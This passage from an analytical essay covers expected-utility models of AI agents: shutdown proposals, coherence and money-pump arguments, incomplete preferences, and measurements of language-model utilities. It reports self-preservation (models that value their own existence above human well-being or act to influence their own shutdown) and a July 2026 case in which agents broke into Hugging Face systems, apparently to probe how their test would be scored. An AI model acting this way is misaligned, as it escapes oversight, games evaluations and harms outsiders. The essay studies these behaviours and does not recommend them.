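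Both Nayebi's and Thornley's agents must be trained to have the intended preferences. Thornley's agent needs no measure of obedience, because it is indifferent to how long it runs and so has no reason to interfere with the switch. Nayebi's agent has a positive reason to keep the switch working, which POST doesn't give Thornley's agent, but someone has to define "deferring" and "keeping the switch accessible" accurately. An optimiser will exploit errors in those definitions, as it would in any other proxy.

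### Objectives that ethics may not allow us to complete

In 2018 Peter Eckersley gave a different reason to avoid complete preferences, based on impossibility theorems in ethics. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a simple conflict of this kind. Population A is a million people with excellent lives. A+ adds another million people whose lives are barely worth living, and leaves the first million just as well off. In B, all two million have lives nearly as good as those in A. Many people judge that A+ is at least as good as A, since the extra lives are worth living and nobody is worse off. They also judge that B is better than A+, because it's more equal and has a higher average, and that A is better than B. No transitive ranking can fit all three judgements.

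Any utility function over these populations must therefore reject at least one judgement. Eckersley concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective function in the strict sense. He suggested leaving some pairs of populations unranked, or spreading probability over several complete rankings. Under the second option, the conflict limits how certain the system can be of all three judgements, because each complete ranking violates at least one. The three probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, so at least one judgement has a probability of no more than 2/3.

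Spreading probability over rankings doesn't by itself make an agent more cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if an agent can't learn more about its reward function, it behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average one. Eckersley's uncertainty about rankings gives a maximiser a reason to defer only if it could learn something from people's answers. If the rankings conflict because ethics has no complete answer, asking Alice reveals which judgement she is willing to give up, and another person might give up a different one. Leaving pairs unranked avoids this problem, but the designer then has to decide what the agent should do when it has no preference.

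### What the notation contributed

Utility functions replace a vague worry about machines that want to survive with exact conditions under which an agent prefers to keep running. The table of shutdown payoffs also covers agents that prefer to shut down. The calculation shows that a single well-chosen shutdown payoff isn't enough, because the utility the agent expects from continuing changes as it works.

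A maximiser defers to a human if it is uncertain about the right things, the human's errors are rare enough, and the human knows enough about the proposed action. In the hotel example, the highest human error rate at which Rob still defers can be 0.31 or 0.012, depending on what Rob believes. So knowing that an AI is uncertain about human values isn't enough to predict that it will defer.

Some of these calculations also give reasons to abandon the standard form of the model. Soares and colleagues suggested that further solutions might abandon utility maximisation entirely, though they didn't know what could replace it. Thornley's proposal drops the completeness axiom, giving one goal strict priority over another violates continuity, and Eckersley argues that ethics may not supply a complete ranking to maximise. Each change addresses a difficulty that the utility model revealed, but an agent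 trained in any of these ways still has to learn the preferences its designer intended.

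## Whether AI systems behave like utility maximisers

The results about power and shutdown that rely on maximisation apply to a real AI system only if it behaves at least roughly like a maximiser. The best-known reason to expect this of advanced systems is the coherence argument. Its premises are that agents who don't maximise expected utility can be led into sure losses and that advanced agents will avoid such losses, and its conclusion is that advanced agents will maximise expected utility.

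### Money pumps and waste

Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. It starts with an apple and 100 pence. It swaps the apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, which leaves it with an apple and 97 pence. After 33 rounds it has an apple and one penny. Economists call a series of trades like this a money pump.

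Omohundro generalised from such cases in a talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009). He claimed that any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, or else be open to exploitation, meaning that it could lose resources and get nothing it values in return.

An agent can waste resources even when no one is swindling it. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. He can spend \$1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or \$100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he chooses the transplant over the machine, he saves two fewer lives and spends \$900,000 more. Once he has made every improvement of this kind, his choices will fit some consistent price for a life, provided each option is small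 compared with his budget. For example, he might accept everything that costs less than \$500,000 per life and reject everything that costs more, even if he would never name a price. An extra \$500,000 would then let him save one more life, so the price is another way to state the shadow price of money.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He adds that a machine much more capable than us might still make no mistakes we could see, in which case we might as well model it as coherent.

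In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) divides the coherence argument into three claims: that violating any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms makes an agent exploitable, that advanced AI won't be exploitable, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would help us predict what it does. He rejects all three, though he thinks a weaker version of the argument survives.

### What the theorems assume

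People who make the coherence argument often cite theorems in support of it. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley objects that none of these theorems shows what the argument requires, which is that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive a utility function from axioms and don't refer to dominated strategies.

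Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. If an agent thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails, it will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads and 70p for one that pays £1 on tails. It then spends £1.30 and gets back £1 however the coin lands. This gives the agent a reason to make its probabilities add up to 1.

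The complete class theorem comes closer. It concerns policies, which specify an action for each possible observation. A policy maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities if no other policy does better in some circumstances and at least as well in all the rest. The election example, in which tossing a coin between plans A and B always beat plan C, used the same idea. The theorem derives the agent's probabilities instead of assuming them, so it avoids one common objection to von Neumann and Morgenstern. But it assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences over what happens in each circumstance, so it can't show that an agent needs such preferences.

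Defenders answer that Yudkowsky's claim was looser than the one Thornley attacks. Yudkowsky claimed that avoiding various kinds of self-defeating behaviour requires corresponding kinds of consistency, and such theorems do exist. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* calls the title "straightforwardly wrong" and thinks that critics need a more compelling case against completeness. Others find it significant that so many different theorems support similar conclusions, and expect someone to find a better theorem. These replies are reasonable if the agent already has complete and transitive preferences over definite outcomes. If it doesn't, the theorems give it no reason to acquire them, and a separate argument is needed.

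A 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend all four axioms of expected utility theory. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume the fourth axiom, completeness. The arguments also depend on assumptions about how agents choose, so their conclusions aren't theorems.

Continuity is a problem even if completeness holds. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept any risk of C for a chance of A. Bales explains that this agent will pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion. The agent gets a lower risk of C for its money each time, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss, though its choices may seem foolish. An AI that put obedience strictly above its task would behave this way, and so might one that assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering.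 Bales suggests either using a model without the continuity axiom or keeping the axiom as a simplification.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, even after we add a dollar to the egg. If the agent were indifferent between the two, it would prefer the egg once we added the dollar.

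Suppose this agent owns the egg and \$10. Someone offers it the album for the egg and the \$10, and then offers it the egg and \$9 for the album. The agent has no preference against either swap, but if it makes both swaps, it loses a dollar. Thornley replies that its preferences don't force it to make both. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, once it has given up the egg and \$10, it will refuse to trade the album for the egg and \$9.

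Thornley proves that this policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences. In the example, it could only do that if the agent preferred the egg and \$9 to the album. In that case, because the agent also prefers the egg and \$10 to the egg and \$9, everything it could get by trading would be worse than what it had, and an agent that looked ahead would never have made the first swap. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive and that the agent knows which offers are coming. Thornley argues that if the agent doesn't know, we can blame any loss on its ignorance and not on its preferences.

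*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes weak efficiency, which means avoiding losses, from strong efficiency, which means taking every available gain and is harder to achieve. The AI researcher John Wentworth once proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for things it strictly prefers to what it has. Such an agent is safe from the money pump above. But if it has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and a dollar, it refuses the first swap and misses the free dollar.

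Wentworth was originally interested in financial markets. Traders with different goals can form a market that nobody can exploit, even though no single utility function describes its behaviour. He argued that we could view any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each of which maximises its own utility and can veto any trade. He retracted part of this in *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell. They argue that such a committee will tend to turn itself into a single utility maximiser.

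In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes every change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes every change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 30%. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities well, the contract shifts 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, so they get mushroom 20% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 40%. Each man's expected utility rises by 0.1. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee can keep finding such contracts until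 its preferences are complete or effectively complete. They acknowledge that John and David have to agree about which offers are likely, and that the two men plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley accepts that the committee can miss certain gains, but blames the short-sighted veto, which is only one way to choose with incomplete preferences. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a better rule. The agent considers whole plans, discards any that is worse than another available plan, and never switches to a plan that was worse than one it could have chosen earlier. An agent that could turn the egg into the album, and the album into the egg and a dollar, would end up with the album or with the egg and a dollar, never with the egg alone. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule neither accept sure losses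 nor pass up sure gains, even under uncertainty.

Petersen argues that an agent following the rule mostly won't fill the gaps in its preferences over time and end up behaving as if they were complete. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water and sets off towards the hay. We can now predict that it will eat the hay, but it could just as well have picked the water, and its preferences haven't changed. If the agent meets options it had never considered, some of its gaps may close in practice, but Petersen proves a limit on how many.

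Some critics reply that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, someone could build a similar agent with complete preferences that would need no special rule and would often be simpler. That may be true, and if training favours simple agents, it's a reason to expect complete preferences. But this is a different argument from the one about exploitation. An agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid sure losses, so avoiding them doesn't show that an AI has a utility function.

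### Pressure to become more coherent

An agent that loses out through incoherence has a reason to change only if the losses exceed the resources needed to prevent them. Bales thinks they often won't. A money pump works only if somebody knows about the agent's odd preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply the goods. Such a person could probably use fraud or threats instead, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect the agent against either.

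Successful institutions can also have incoherent preferences. In Bales's example, a company board has three members. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, its preferences are circular, even if each member's preferences are transitive. Many companies use majority votes despite strong competition, so either circular preferences do them little harm or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

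Making an AI coherent also takes effort that developers could spend making it better at, say, finance. Calculating expected utility over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable, so an AI could at most approximate it. An incoherent AI that designs its own successor has another reason to hesitate before making it coherent. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a coherent successor has to lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would see as paying to make things worse.

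Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation will push advanced AI towards behaving like an expected utility maximiser, mainly in situations it often faces or where someone is likely to exploit it. He doesn't claim that the effect will be large.

Grace reaches a similar view in her AI Impacts essay and explains where the pressure would come from. An incoherent agent may want to reform itself, its makers may want to reform it, and coherent agents may outcompete it. Suppose an assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for \$5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to \$7 that adds morning classes, followed by a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying \$6 for something worse than the \$5 membership. If the assistant actually wants its user to have money and a good membership, both it and anyone who employs it have a reason to change how it weighs the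 two, even though an outside observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals.

Grace uses this to answer Shah's twitching robot, whose behaviour fits a utility function that values exactly those twitches. Whether the robot is under pressure to change depends on its internal workings. If it has preferences that twitching doesn't satisfy, and can notice this, it will tend to do something else.

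She also expects the change to make agents more goal-directed. Suppose an agent will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, depending on how the offer is phrased. The easiest repair is to settle on a rate of about twelve. The agent then wants the same things as before and wastes less in getting them. The agent is much less likely to end up wanting a particular sequence of trades for its own sake. Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

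Grace and Shah disagree less than they seem to. Shah argued against the claim that any intelligent system must have goals. Grace assumes that a system already has something like goals and asks whether it will come to pursue them more consistently. Shah found this distinction helpful when she drew it in their discussion, and said he would think about how to clarify his post. If both are right, we need to know what a particular system's preferences are like before we can tell whether coherence matters for it.

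As Bales points out, we also need to know something about an agent's beliefs. An agent that wants only money and spends all it has on lottery tickets is still maximising expected utility if it is certain that every ticket will win.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models already have preferences that a utility function can describe. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, two outcomes at a time and asked each model to answer "A" or "B" for the state of the world it would prefer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

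There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so Mazeika and colleagues used a procedure that picked out the most informative pairs. They fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. In this statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next, following a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

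where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it should do so about 69% of the time. The fit uses 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. If these numbers accurately predict choices between pairs that played no part in the fitting, they are a much shorter description of the model's answers than a list would be.

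Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models got larger. Larger models also gave more decisive answers and were more consistent across different versions of the same question. Circular preferences were rarer in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced a circular preference, compared with the 25% expected if a model answered every question at random.

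This is good evidence that larger models give orderly answers rather than mostly noise. It is weaker evidence that the models have values, because a program that always picked the longer description would also have almost no circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues have a better reason to think that something more general lies behind the answers. They modified one model's preferences to match those of a citizen assembly, and the resulting fall in political bias carried over to new scenarios.

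The measured utilities also differ from von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which come from attitudes to gambles. The Thurstonian model instead estimates the spacing between utilities from how consistently a language model chooses. If the language model always picks a free holiday over a free coffee, and always picks a cure for cancer over a free coffee, those answers alone don't show which gap is larger. For the two kinds of utility to agree, a language model whose measured utilities for three outcomes are 0, 6 and 10 has to prefer the middle outcome to a coin toss between the other two, which has an expected utility of 5. Mazeika and colleagues test for this expected utility property separately.

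"Utility Engineering" interprets decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. A model that picks a Fabergé egg half the time and a wedding album half the time could be indifferent between them or have a gap. Thornley's test would be to add a dollar to the egg and ask again. Under the Thurstonian model, anything that raises the egg's mean utility makes the model choose it more often, if the variances stay the same. With a gap, the proportion might stay at a half until the bonus became quite large. The distinction matters for Thornley's shutdown proposal, which relies on agents having gaps between runs of different lengths.

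### Wording, order and context

Asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers cancels any bias towards the first option, but the average can hide how much the order matters. Suppose a model picks a certain outcome every time it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The average is 80%, which looks like a fairly firm preference, yet changing the order changes the answer in 40% of cases. A model that always answers "A" averages 50% for every pair and so looks indifferent between all outcomes. High averages are more trustworthy, because a model that picks an outcome 95% of the time overall must pick it at least 90% of the time in each order. Larger models are more decisive, so order can affect their answers less.

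Context is harder to deal with, because agents at work have long instructions, tools and a history of earlier steps, while a question about two outcomes has very little of this. In the shutdown experiments that Thorstad describes, for example, clearer instructions changed what some models did. An agent could have the same utility function under both sets of instructions and learn from the clearer ones what people want. Even so, nobody could have predicted both results from a single question about whether the model would rather keep running.

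The answers in *Utility Engineering* are also mainly stated preferences, which come from asking the model and not from watching what it does. A language model can't keep a parrot, so its answer about wanting one may reflect what it has learned about people who can. Mazeika and colleagues report that some models value their own existence above human well-being, and for this reason they consider existing controls on what models say inadequate. If such a preference governs behaviour, we should expect an agent to give up something it was told to achieve in order to keep running, under many different instructions. The paper mentions earlier experiments on actual choices, where models behaved rationally in small tasks such as dividing a budget, but those covered only a handful of situations.

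A money pump would be a more direct test. An experimenter could find tools that an agent ranks in a circle when asked, give the agent a budget and a job, and offer to swap each tool for the next one in the circle for a fee. If the agent paid to go all the way round, its stated preferences would have predicted its behaviour, and it would not have acted like a maximiser. If it refused, this would show that it handled trades differently from questions.

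### Agents that exceed their task

Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it creates some of the pressure that Grace and Bales describe. Bales notes that this pressure acts in the training environment, which is a reason to expect maximising behaviour mostly in similar situations. Cullen and colleagues found that models trained with a conventional reward gave something up to influence their own shutdown more often than models with POST training did, which is some evidence about the effects of ordinary rewards. Both groups had reinforcement training, so the result shows that the kind of reward matters, but not whether reinforcement learning in general makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Showing that would require a comparison with models that had no reinforcement training.

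In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. In a brief independent investigation published in August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would be scored.

This is evidence that current agents can pursue a task persistently, using means that nobody asked them to use and that harm outsiders. Finding out how a scorer works is useful for almost any test, so the behaviour also fits the idea of an instrumental goal. But several kinds of agent could behave this way. One might want the highest score and investigate the scorer because it expects that to help. Another might have learned during training to look for the scorer, and do so out of habit.

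Changing the situation could show whether an agent investigates the scorer to get a high score or out of habit. If investigating clearly lowered the score, an agent that wanted a high score would stop, while one acting out of habit might continue. If the agent could choose between a certain score of 60 and an even chance of 0 or 100, an agent that maximised its expected score would take the 60. An agent with some other utility function over scores might gamble, but its choices in further gambles would have to fit the same function. A record of one break-in, however detailed, can't show how the agent would act in these other situations.

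We'd also want to know what the agent does when its task changes. Suppose that after the hacking test, someone asks the same agent to summarise a report. If it abandons the scorer and writes a good summary, it may still have a stable utility function, one that values doing well at whatever task it is given. But that function gives it no reason to protect itself or collect resources for use after the current task. The arguments about power and shutdown apply to such an agent within a task, and they become more worrying as tasks get longer. To apply them across tasks, we'd need evidence that the agent gives up some success on its current task to get something it wants after that task ends.

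Incidents in which agents work together, as they did in July, raise a further difficulty. Bales's board example shows that a group's choices can be circular even if every member's preferences are coherent. Finding a utility function that fits one agent would therefore not provide one for the group, and circular behaviour by the group would not show that its members lacked utility functions.
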